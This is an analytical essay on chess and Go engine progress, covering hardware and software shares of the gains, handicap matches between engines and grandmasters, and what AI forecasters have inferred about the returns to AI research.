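Testing old programs on new computers is harder. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, one of the stronger engines of the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, which shows that it is much weaker but not by how much. The two engines' published ratings differ by 1,129 points, and at that gap the weaker engine would get one draw in about 2,200 games.

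*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. In games of 30 seconds or less, version 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match version 13. A good home processor of 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013, and an eightfold increase in computing power raised version 3's rating by 189 points.

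Hippke compared those 189 points with the gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. He concluded that computing power explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress. This overstates hardware's share. CCRL and the Stockfish team both test engines on equal hardware, so their gaps include only the software gain, and the total gain is the gap plus 189. Hardware therefore contributed 33 per cent using CCRL's gap and 23 per cent using the team's. Counting doublings instead of points gives three for hardware and five for software, which makes hardware's share 38 per cent. About a third is a fair summary for those eight years, though Hippke tested only very fast games.

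Regan's example of a smartphone beating a much faster computer comes from a match in September 2014. Albert Silver organised it after hearing two strong players claim that engines owed all their recent gains to hardware (Silver, *Komodo 8*, 2014). He ran Komodo 8 on a phone and Deep Shredder 10, an engine from 2006, on a four-core desktop. Komodo took about 50 times as long to search 20 ply from the starting position on the phone as on the desktop. Komodo won the match 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

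Six games is a small sample, but two equal players who draw half their games would produce a score that lopsided in the phone's favour only about 2 per cent of the time. Readers raised stronger objections. Deep Shredder was written before the desktop's processor existed and may not have used it well. One reader thought that phones were only eight to ten times slower, but another timed a chess engine on his phone and computer and found the phone 41 times slower. The match therefore shows that eight years of software progress were worth more than a fiftyfold difference in speed, or more than a somewhat smaller difference if Deep Shredder used the desktop less well than Komodo would have.

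Laskos's *Some fun with Komodo 8* compared Komodo with Shredder 6, from 2002. When both engines searched ten ply, they scored almost equally over 100 games, but Shredder examined about 2.3 million positions per move and Komodo 64,000. Laskos estimated that Shredder also took twice as long per position, which would mean it needed 80 times as long as Komodo to search ten ply. In his other test games, Shredder was only about 20 per cent slower per position, which would reduce the ratio to about 44. With equal time, Komodo scored 99½ out of 100.

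| Engines | Where they were equal | Extra computing the older engine needed | Software gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) and Stockfish 8 (2016) | level of the 1995 champion | ×50 | 20% |
| Shredder 6 (2002) and Komodo 8 (2014) | search of ten ply | ×44 to ×80 | 37 to 44% |
| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) and Komodo 8 (2014) | not reached, Komodo still ahead | more than ×50 | more than 63% |
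| Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021) | fast games on a modern computer | ×32 | 54% |

The yearly gain is larger in the later comparisons. Software may have improved faster after 2006, but the later comparisons were also made at higher levels of play, where old engines make poor use of extra computing power. The tests don't show how much each contributed, because nobody ran the same pair of engines at both levels.

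### Programs written for bigger machines

Developers have good reasons to write for the machines they have. Hippke explained to Christiano that games in the best-known engine championships last from a few minutes to 90 minutes, while developers run most of their tests in games lasting under a minute. At either speed, a modern engine can search millions of positions per move. Developers don't tune engines for a few thousand positions per move, so how well an engine plays under that limit is accidental.

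Some methods also help only when an engine can search deeply. Searching most moves less deeply makes an engine miss tactics if it can look only a few moves ahead, but it helps a great deal when the saved computation lets the engine look 20 moves ahead. Similarly, in the Stockfish team's matches between versions 14 and 17, the newer version's efficiency advantage grew in longer games.

Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a Pentium-era computer. The larger networks would not fit in the memory of older machines. Because a new method can be better on one computer and useless on another, the measured improvement in software depends on the computer used.

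### What a doubling is worth

Each doubling of computing power adds less playing strength than the previous one. Hippke measured this by playing Stockfish 8 against a copy that could examine half as many positions, then halving again, 12 times in all.

| Positions per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
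| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

The doublings at the low end gained between 86 and 335 points each, and the last one gained 14. The individual measurements are noisy. Hippke played only 100 games for some of the doublings at the high end, too few to distinguish a gain of 14 points from one of 35, but the overall decline in gains is much larger than the noise.

Chess programmers' rule of thumb of 70 points per doubling fits only the middle of this range. The gain fell below 70 points at about 4 million positions per move for Houdini 3, from 2013, and at about 1 million for Stockfish 8. Christiano wondered whether chess imposes such steep diminishing returns or whether developers had mostly optimized their engines for smaller searches.

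Part of the decline in Elo gained per doubling comes from draws. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair had the engine Gaviota play copies of itself that could examine twice as many positions. When he excluded draws, the gain from each doubling shrank much less as the quality of play rose. The extra search was still improving the engine's play, but the ordinary rating formula reflected less and less of that improvement.

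Extrapolating the decline in gains per doubling to find a maximum rating is risky. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, where the first two doublings of thinking time gained 144 and 133 points, Laskos suggested that a doubling would gain nothing once Komodo reached 3700 to 3800 on CCRL's scale. He later withdrew some of his more general claims about the relationship between thinking time and strength.

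Go programs gain more than chess programs from each doubling of computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey of how quickly software improves, collected tests of three Go programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. In the middle of the tested range, a doubling gained around 100 Elo points, so the faster copy won about 65 per cent of its games. The gains shrank with further doublings, as they do in chess. KataGo's developers estimate that a doubling gains 150 to 250 points on their own scale.

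### Estimates from rating histories

Grace estimated the likely effect of faster computers and subtracted it from the total gain, rather than testing old programs on new computers or the reverse. By her account, chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades. She attributed roughly half of each gain to hardware, but called the chess estimates "very noisy".

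Grace's analysis of SSDF's change of computer in 2008 shows how noisy estimates of the gain from hardware are. The new machines had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average engine gained 120 points. Grace allowed 30 to 60 points for each doubling of cores and 30 for the operating system. That left at most 30 points for doubling the processor speed, half of what forum users usually assume.

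She also criticised David Levy and Monty Newborn's older argument that, between 1978 and 1989, each extra level of search from faster computers added 200 points to the best program's rating. That would mean software contributed nothing in those 11 years. Programs and computers both improved over that period, so comparing the two trends can't show which caused the gain.

Thompson and colleagues had the same problem but much more data. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of 31 chess programs against the logarithm of the positions each examined per second, and another to 104 results by Go programs and the speed of their hardware. A tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 points per doubling. Computing explained 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 per cent in Go. Deep Blue's designers had planned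 on about 200 points for a tenfold increase.

The 88 per cent measures how closely the ratings follow the line, not the share of progress that hardware caused. Suppose that better software and faster computers each add 20 points a year, and that computing power grows by 38 per cent a year, the average that Thompson and colleagues found for chess. Every program would then lie exactly on a line that rises about 285 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Computing power would explain 100 per cent of the variation in ratings, although it caused only half of the gain, or about 143 points per tenfold increase.

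In Go, too, the share of progress that computing would account for differs from the share of variation it explains. Computing for Go grew by 95 per cent a year. At 246 points per tenfold increase, that would account for about 71 of the 84 points that programs gained in an average year, or about 85 per cent of the progress, but computing explained only 49 per cent of the variation. The results are scattered, partly because Thompson and colleagues had to infer ratings from handicaps.

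They answered the criticism about cause by citing experiments in which extra computing had improved results in these fields, and by arguing that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help. Both arguments support the claim that computing helps, and matches between fast and slow copies of the same engine confirm it. But neither argument shows how much of the progress came from computing and how much from the software that improved alongside it.

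In an appendix to the paper, Thompson and colleagues related changes in ratings to changes in computing, which removes the trend the two share. In Go, the rating gain per tenfold increase in computing fell only from 246 to 209 points. In chess it fell from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55. Computing explained 3 per cent of the variation in chess. They describe this as a stricter test, because programmers may need years to take full advantage of a new machine. At 93 points per tenfold increase, hardware would account for about 13 of the 37.6 points that chess programs gained per year.

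| Estimate for chess | Period | Share from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, estimated hardware effect | about four decades to 2013 | about half |
| Thompson and colleagues, ratings and computing | 1957–2019 | 90% |
| Thompson and colleagues, changes in both | 1957–2019 | about 35% |
| Christiano, swap at the 1995 level | 1995–2016 | at least 64% |
| Hippke, swap between Stockfish versions, recalculated | 2013–2021 | 23 to 38% |

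The swap tests are stronger evidence than the regressions because the testers changed one thing at a time. The difference between Christiano's and Hippke's results is probably real, because computers improved more between 1995 and 2016 than between 2013 and 2021, and a program of 1995 strength gains much more from a doubling of computing power than one of 2013 strength.

### Computing for training and computing for play

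All these estimates count only the computing an engine uses while it plays. An engine with a neural network also needs computing beforehand to train the network. Jones (2021) trained many small versions of AlphaZero on the board game Hex and found that they could reach the same strength with more training and less search, or the reverse. He also found that the strength reachable with a fixed amount of computing falls predictably as the board gets larger, so researchers can estimate how much computing a big game needs from experiments on small boards, which need less.

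The trade works because a network trained to match the choices of a search leaves later searches less to correct.

KataGo's history gives a rough idea of how much extra training can reduce the computing a Go engine needs per move. By June 2022 its training had used about 42 times as much computing as its 2019 run, and its network needed almost 80 times less computing per move to play as well as the 2019 network did with a very deep search. The developers had also changed the size of the network and improved their methods, so the extra training does not explain the whole reduction.

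Whether it is more efficient to use computing for training or for search depends on how many games the engine will play, because training happens once and search happens on every move. AlphaZero's chess training took about 45,000 TPU-hours, as much computing as more than 3,000 games of its long match against Stockfish. DeepMind would have wasted most of that training on a single six-game match, but volunteers who download an open network can use its training for millions of games.

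When a swap test counts only the hardware used for play, gains from training are counted as software gains. One reader of Christiano's post used Go to argue that this makes such tests misleading. KataGo, running on one processor core and looking at one position per move, had a rank of 5 dan on the Online Go Server, which older programs could not reach even on large clusters of computers. A swap test would show an enormous software gain. But the reader thought most of the gain came from hardware, because nobody could have trained such a network on old computers and the methods were comparatively old.

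Christiano reduced this problem in chess by using Stockfish 8, which has a handwritten evaluation. He did not remove it, because Stockfish's developers had still chosen their changes with millions of test games, and programmers in 1995 did not have the computing power to run that many.

### How computing grew before and after the crossing

Mac Hack examined ten positions a second in 1968, and Deep Blue examined 200 million in 1997. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second in its matches with AlphaZero.

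Ordinary computers kept improving, but more slowly. Hippke's speeds for Stockfish 8 rise from 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989 to 777,000 on one core of the two-core Athlon that CCRL adopted in 2007, and to 71 million on a 16-core processor from 2021. The table counts both cores of the Athlon.

| Computing measured | Before the crossing | After the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chess machines, positions per second | +79% a year (1968–1997) | −6% a year (1997–2017) |
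| Home computers running Stockfish 8 | +50% a year (1989–2007) | +31% a year (2007–2021) |
| Go programs while playing | +95% a year (average since 1990) | from 48 TPUs to 4 (2016–2017) |
| Training of KataGo | none | +140% a year (2019–2024) |

The cost of the hardware that Go programs played on peaked in 2008, when MoGo ran on supercomputers, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo. DeepMind then used less hardware for play but far more computing for training, so the total computing behind the best Go program kept growing for at least another year.

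Faster computers added an estimated 13 to 20 rating points a year to SSDF's leading chess engines from 1997 to 2006, and about 9 a year from then until 2020. Hardware's contribution fell because computing power grew more slowly and each doubling of it added fewer points.

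## Games at odds: how far engines are ahead of people

Strong players mostly stopped playing top engines without a handicap after 2006, so rating lists are a poor guide to how engines compare with people. Odds games, in which the engine gives the human a handicap, make the comparison possible. The break-even handicap, at which a strong human scores half the points, measures the gap between engines and human players at the time, so it needs no separate adjustment for improvement in human play.

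Most of the chess evidence below comes from matches that the grandmaster Larry Kaufman organised or reported. He worked on the engines Rybka and then Komodo, and he now runs Leela Chess Zero's odds programs on his home computers. Anyone can check the scores, but his work on engines could bias his estimates of what they imply.

Time controls in this section are written as minutes for the game plus seconds added per move, so 90+30 is a slow tournament game and 3+2 is blitz.

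### Pawns, 2007 to 2016

In *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* (2008), Kaufman says his goal was for Rybka to beat a grandmaster at "pawn and move", a common handicap in the nineteenth century. The stronger side plays Black without the f7 pawn, which stands next to the king. The missing pawn exposes the king and doesn't make it easier to bring any other piece into play.

| Date | Engine | Opponent | Handicap | Time | Engine's score |
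|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Rybka | Jaan Ehlvest | a different pawn each game | 45+10 | 5½–2½ |
| 2007 | Rybka | Joel Benjamin | a different pawn each game | 60+30 | 4½–3½ |
| March 2008 | Rybka | Roman Dzindzichashvili | a different pawn each game, Rybka always Black | 45+10 | 4–4 |
| July 2008 | Rybka 3 | Roman Dzindzichashvili | f7 pawn | 30+20 | 2½–1½ |
| September 2008 | Rybka 3 | Vadim Milov | three kinds | 90+30 | 3½–4½ |
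| January 2016 | Komodo | Hikaru Nakamura | four kinds | 45+15 | 2½–1½ |

The July 2008 match could easily have ended in a tie. Dzindzichashvili was two pawns ahead in the third game but ran short of time and offered a draw. Kaufman then had Rybka play out the final position against itself, and White won. Rybka also played Benjamin in 2008, in a match where draws counted as wins for him. It still won 6–2, or 7–1 by normal scoring, according to Kaufman in *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match* (2022).

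Milov, rated 2705 and ranked 28th in the world, was a stronger opponent. *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008) reports that he scored ½ out of 2 as White in ordinary games and 1½ out of 2 when Rybka played without its f7 pawn. He scored 2½ out of 4 at odds of the exchange, in which Rybka started without a rook and Milov without a knight.

Kaufman used the match to estimate Rybka's rating on the human scale. From games between engines, he estimated that the f7 handicap was worth about 500 Elo points to a 2700 player, the exchange about 450 and the White pieces about 50. The handicaps averaged 363 points over the eight games, which added to Milov's rating gives 3068. Rybka scored slightly under half, so its performance rating was about 3025. Taking other matches into account, Kaufman put its strength against top humans at 3000 to 3100. Engine rating lists suggested about 3200,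 but he thought that games between engines exaggerated rating differences by about a quarter. His estimate depends on handicap values that he extrapolated from fast games, but it supports the view that Rybka 3 was a few hundred points ahead of the best humans in 2008.

In June 2008, starting without a knight was still far too large a handicap for Rybka. It lost all four games to John Meyer, who held the title of FIDE Master, two levels below grandmaster.

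Nakamura was one of the world's top ten players when he faced Komodo in January 2016. Kaufman announced the time limits in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*, and ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) gives the games with his comments. Nakamura drew three games, one in which Komodo started without its f7 pawn, one without its f2 pawn and one down the exchange. In the exchange game, his advantage grew to almost two pawns before he lost it. He lost the fourth game, which he started with three extra moves.

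Komodo played these games much as it would have played another engine. In the first, it simplified into an easy draw, and Kaufman remarked that engines assume the opponent will see whatever they see, "a poor assumption for a handicap game". Komodo's ordinary strength was not enough to make up for starting a whole piece down. The grandmaster David Smerdon beat it 5–1 at knight odds in 2020, as he recounts in *Knight Slays Dragon*, even though he blundered the extra piece back early in the first game of that match.

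### Knights, rooks and queens, 2024 to 2026

Leela's developers changed how an engine plays when it is behind. They first used a contempt setting, which makes the engine avoid draws and play as if its opponent will make mistakes. Sadler, the grandmaster who commented on Leela's championship games, wrote that in odds chess, creating and keeping tension matters much more than playing the best moves. An engine sometimes has to sacrifice more pawns to keep the game tense.

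Contempt worked poorly when more material was missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary network overlooked weak pawns when its bishops were missing, as if the bishops were still there. The developers then trained a separate network on games in which White was the stronger player.

| Date | Opponent | Piece missing | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
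| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 3+2 in 6 of 10 games | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | 3+2 in 10 of 14 games | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 8½–½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
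| November 2025 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen, against a missing knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

The Navara and Liang matches give a rough estimate of how much the new network helped, because Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes the two players as almost identically rated. In the 3+2 games, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 against the old version, and Liang scored 2 out of 10 against the new one. The difference suggests an improvement of more than 400 Elo points in nine months. With so few games, that estimate could be off by 200, but the improvement would still be larger than the few dozen points a year that engines ordinarily gained. The Lenderman match, which Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) calls unofficial, also used the new network.

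Even the best players soon lost most of their blitz games at knight odds. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Kaufman reports that Nakamura scored 12.5 per cent against a version of LeelaKnightOdds that had already played 80 games against players in the world's top 50. Those players had scored 4 per cent, without a win. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player needed a blitz rating of 3200 on the chess site Lichess to break even at knight odds in 5+3 games, compared with Magnus Carlsen's rating of 3131.

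Nakamura did better when Leela gave a rook, but he had expected the larger handicap to help more, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). He also drew a match at queen odds with one minute per side. Leela gave a queen to Ehlvest, then 63, in another match with three minutes per side and won three games out of four. Rybka had given him one pawn in 2007, though with far more time to think.

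Handicaps worth between a rook and a queen produce close contests at blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an open challenge in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a series of 30 games. Leela scored over 86 per cent in about 300 games, most of them with three minutes per player and no increment, so Kaufman allowed a one-second increment. In more than 400 further games, Xiong was the only player to finish ahead.

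Slow games gave people a much better chance. Benjamin was rated 2473 when he played Leela at 60+30 and beat it by a point. In November 2025 players at a Jerusalem club, the strongest an International Master rated 2463 and the lowest rated 1900, played 31 slow games at rook odds for prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates a performance rating of 2321 for Leela, and 2417 in its games against the titled players. Kaufman checked the games with Stockfish and found that nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent on Lichess's measure.

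He concluded that slow games would be even at rook odds for a player rated about 2400 and at knight odds for one rated about 2600. The first estimate is based on 31 games. The second is less secure, because Benjamin won with a rating well below 2600 and Leela won the only two knight-odds games at the Jerusalem event. But Leela had become stronger since the Benjamin match. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Blass (2025) quotes Kaufman as saying that he raised the limit on positions per move from 20,000 to 30,000 after the third game, and that Leela outscored Benjamin from then on.

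By Kaufman's piece values, the handicap a grandmaster needs to break even with an engine in slow games rose from about 1½ pawns in 2008 to about three in 2025. Much of that increase may have come from the specialised network in 2024.

### Why a handicap is not a rating

The time limit can affect the result more than an extra piece does. Leela at rook odds performed at 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters and at 2321 in the slow Jerusalem games, a difference of almost 600 points. Kaufman puts the usual difference in quality between blitz and slow chess at about 500 points, so odds seem to widen it. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the side giving odds. So if a player is strong enough to win at a given handicap, some time limit will make the match fair. Kaufman guessed that the fair limit for Nakamura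 at knight odds was 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move.

Leela moved at roughly blitz speed even in the slow events. Its results therefore understate how well an engine would do with as much time as its opponent, though nobody has tested by how much.

An odds engine also needs different skills from an engine built for level games. Leela's odds versions avoid exchanges and choose moves that are hard to answer. Kaufman argued in a forum discussion that avoiding exchanges is right against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 in material is better than being behind 5 to 4. In his tests, the odds versions did far better than normal engines against programs trained to imitate humans. So the break-even handicap can rise because engines get better at giving odds, even if their strength in level games hardly changes.

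People also improve at odds games. Xiong lost on his first day of the challenge and said many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped. After his 2008 match, Milov thought he could do much better now that he knew Rybka's weaknesses. Results against players who have never faced such an engine probably make the gap look larger than it would be after practice.

Published estimates of how much Elo extra material is worth contradict each other. In 2008, Kaufman valued the f7 pawn at about 500 points. The Leela team's 2024 rule is about 70 points per unit of material, which makes a knight worth only 210. Both could be roughly right in their own setting, because a pawn can decide a slow game between very strong players, while a blitz player often loses an extra piece anyway. Since no single rate converts missing pieces into rating points, these matches can't extend the human rating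 scale up to today's engines.

Leela's odds versions had played a million games by December 2025, but hardly any were slow games for prize money. No player from the world's top ten has faced Leela at knight odds in a published match at tournament speed.

### Stones in Go

Handicap stones are part of ordinary Go, so they should measure the gap between engines and people better than removing chess pieces does. In January 2018 Ke Jie, who had lost to AlphaGo on level terms the year before, took a two-stone handicap against Tencent's program FineArt and resigned after 77 moves. One game isn't enough to tell whether two stones were far too few or nearly enough to make the game even.

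Professionals used to guess that they would need about three stones against a perfect player, but published ratings imply a much larger gap. At the 230 points per rank on DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo Zero's lead of just over 1,500 points would be worth six or seven stones. Ratings based on games between related programs may be too high. Alternatively, strong players may waste less of a head start, so that a stone is worth more than 230 points at their level. A series of games at three and four stones between top professionals and KataGo would help decide between these explanations.

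Such a series would also have to exclude the cyclic attack, because handicap stones measure the gap only when the human is trying to play good Go.

### What people learned from engines

Human ratings can't show whether people as a whole have improved, because they only compare players within one pool. Researchers instead use a strong engine to judge the quality of moves from different years.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, examined the quality of 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players. They found that it improved mostly steadily over four decades, at all ages, with no distinct periods of rapid improvement. Only the youngest top players gained markedly in the late 1990s, when strong programs and the internet reached ordinary homes. Engines based on neural networks have had no significant effect on the best players so far. The paper's introduction also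 describes a marked improvement in the late 2010s, but its abstract does not support that.

Other evidence that Bilalić and colleagues review suggests that computers helped players who had lacked good opponents or coaches. Gaessler and Piezunka found that West German players, who could buy chess computers in the 1980s, improved more than Soviet players, who could not. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at 15 years and 6 months, and his record lasted until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. Cheap databases and online opponents arrived at the same time as strong engines, so the improvement can't be credited to engines alone.

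Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. Their 2023 paper reports that decisions suddenly became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions. The method counts a memorised opening as a better decision, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar positions.

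The difference between the games may reflect how much players still had to learn from engines. Chess players had been learning from strong programs for two decades before AlphaZero, whereas Go professionals had no program worth studying until 2016.

Neither study converts the human gains into rating points or stones. In chess, grandmasters improved between 2008 and 2025 but needed about twice the head start in 2025 that they had needed in 2008, so they did not close the gap with engines. In Go, professionals probably made up some of AlphaGo's lead, while KataGo gained at least several hundred points on its own scale over the same years. Without regular handicap matches, there is no way to tell whether the gap in Go is wider or narrower than it was in 2017.

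## What AI forecasters have inferred from games

People who forecast AI progress often use chess and Go as evidence because these are among the few skills in which machines have gone from beginner to far beyond the best humans. Forecasters have drawn conflicting conclusions from the same record.

### Decades within the human range

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, used games to estimate how long a machine of ordinary human ability would take to reach the level of an Einstein. Chess programs beat better and better players for about four decades before they passed Kasparov. Go programs were progressing similarly, and backgammon programs had taken about two decades. Machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to be improving gradually. Most skills that machines had mastered within years were easy or narrow, such as arithmetic. Grace concluded that general AI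 would also take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. Combining many skills that improve gradually, at different times, probably wouldn't make the overall change much more sudden.

According to AI Impacts, chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner strength in 1957 to the strength of Rybka in 2006. Grace puts the figure for Go at more than 30 years. Image recognition is an exception, as programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020).

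How long engines took to cross the human range depends on where that range begins. Much of it lies between people who have hardly played and people who have trained for years, but a forecaster may care more about the gap between a competent professional and the best in the world. Engines crossed that gap in less time. Cray Blitz reached a master's rating in 1981, 25 years before Rybka passed Kasparov's record rating. Zen beat a 2-dan amateur in a match in 2012, about five years before AlphaGo passed the best professionals.

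Go programs also crossed the human range unevenly. After years of slow progress, AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating the world's leading players in 15 months. New methods and far more computing power explain that jump better than anything special about human level. Go therefore gives no reason to expect a jump whenever machines reach human level, but it shows that one can happen there.

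Grace gave reasons why general AI might cross the human range faster. Hardware may have driven most of the progress in games, while better algorithms or more training data might drive general AI. Human thinking may also benefit more from extra hardware than chess programs do. She estimated that doubling the size of a brain would add about 300 Elo points, compared with 30 to 60 points for doubling a chess program's hardware. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, which gives a gain of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence. She converted that gain to Elo with a published figure that she called unjustified.

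The brain estimate is very shaky, because a correlation between people doesn't show what would happen if someone's brain doubled in size. The contrast with chess programs is also smaller than it looks, since Stockfish 8 gained about 225 points per doubling of compute between ratings of 1900 and 2800, which covers most strong human players.

### The price of going beyond human examples

Some forecasters expect AI to catch up with people quickly and then improve more slowly. Human writing and games are easy to obtain, so a system can learn from them what people have already worked out. Once it matches the best people, they can't supply better examples, and new ones have to come from experiments or large amounts of computation. Some of these forecasters expect only a mild slowdown, because strong AI systems would also help produce more data and computing power.

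Chess is a poor test of this argument because copying human games did little to help engines catch up with humans. Go is a better test, and there human games saved DeepMind less than a day of self-play, or about 1.6 million games.

Later gains took more computing and testing. Between June 2020 and June 2022, each doubling of KataGo's training compute added only 100 to 200 Elo points. In chess, each point that Stockfish 15 gained took about 22 million test games.

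Go supports the claim that further improvement takes more compute, but it doesn't show that the compute needed jumps when a program runs out of human examples. AlphaGo Zero used the same training method before and after it passed AlphaGo Lee, and each game of self-play took about the same amount of compute in both periods. The compute needed to improve can rise at every level without human level making any difference.

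### Human examples as a limit

Others read AlphaGo Zero as evidence that learning from human examples limits machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long argued that AI might improve very suddenly, made this case early, in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). He thought the program's success without human games confirmed that the skills people have accumulated are poor. He also stressed how quickly it had improved and how far one laboratory had pulled ahead with a fairly simple design. He thought that if nobody else could build such a program, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

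The economist Robin Hanson responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claims about Go on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson accepted that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference, but held that most gains come from many small ones and from detailed practice. Stockfish fits this description well, since its largest single improvement, the switch to a neural network, added 93 Elo points out of a total gain of about 1,100. Go fits it less well, because two changes to AlphaGo Zero's network each added around 600 points. DeepMind's advantage in method didn't last, because Facebook and groups of volunteers soon rebuilt the program.

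Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use results from games to support a forecast about AI in general. Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton is a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They argue that imitation can make a system competent in many fields but probably not superhuman. They think people have used, or will soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong system in mathematics, coding and science. New data would have to improve as the system does, because a fixed method of producing examples soon stops helping. They argue that a system's own experience can provide such data. They cite AlphaZero, which kept improving with larger networks, more games and more thinking time, and which found new strategies in chess and Go.

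The game record supports part of this. DeepMind's network did lag when it was trained only to imitate humans, and programs trained by self-play easily passed human level. But the record doesn't show that starting from human examples slows a program down. AlphaGo Master started from them and became far stronger than any professional. It was weaker than AlphaGo Zero, but that may have had other causes. KataGo learned faster when its developer supplied facts about Go.

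Removing human examples also helped far less in chess than in Go. It may speed progress most where people have had the least success turning their knowledge into a program, as in Go before 2015.

### Would AI that improves AI speed up or fade?

Stockfish also comes up in arguments about AI systems that could do all AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect such systems to soon do as much research as millions of top human researchers. They think software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that it might then double every month or two. Whether progress would keep accelerating on the same hardware depends on r, the returns to research.

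In their model, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the hardware can run. Improvements also get harder to find, so the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. The table applies this formula to a first doubling that takes one month.

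| r | Where an estimate is near this value | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Stockfish | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1.0 | dividing line | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.4 | training of image-recognition systems | 5 days | 4.8 months |
| 1.6 | reinforcement learning, data needed for training | 3 days | 4 months |

Progress that slows over time could still begin with a burst. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days, the first year would bring about five years' worth of progress at today's rate, the second year one and a half, and the third year one.

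They estimate that r for AI software is roughly 1 to 4. Chess is the only field in their list with a central estimate below 1, and they give it little weight because the chess programs in the analysis "don't depend on deep learning". That is only partly true, because the largest jump in the data that Erdil and colleagues used came when Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020.

Two better reasons for caution about the chess figure are that the conversion from Elo points to speed is doubtful and that the figure counts tests on volunteers' computers as research. Because of the second, it mostly reflects the return to more computing for experiments, whereas automated researchers on fixed hardware would add ideas and labour without adding computers.

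That difference matters to critics who expect a shortage of computing to hold automated research back. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, accounting for this shortage cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. The calculation gives computing a weight of about two thirds in research, leaving a third for researchers. The same cut would lower the image-recognition estimate from 1.4 to about 0.5, but an r of 4 would stay above 1.

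Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Evidence from games offers some support. Experiments on small Hex boards predicted results on larger ones, and Stockfish's developers screen changes in ten-second games. But confirming one small change to Stockfish's search still took about 209,000 test games. Better ideas would reduce the number of failed tests, but they wouldn't make small gains much easier to detect.

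Neither game has the feedback loop that Eth and Davidson describe, because engines such as Stockfish don't write their own improvements. Self-play comes closest, since a stronger network produces better training games for the next one. KataGo's gains from self-play shrank sharply after June 2020, even though the computing power used for training grew. But self-play improves only the network, and people still invent the training methods, so KataGo's slowdown can't show whether progress would speed up if AI systems invented better methods.

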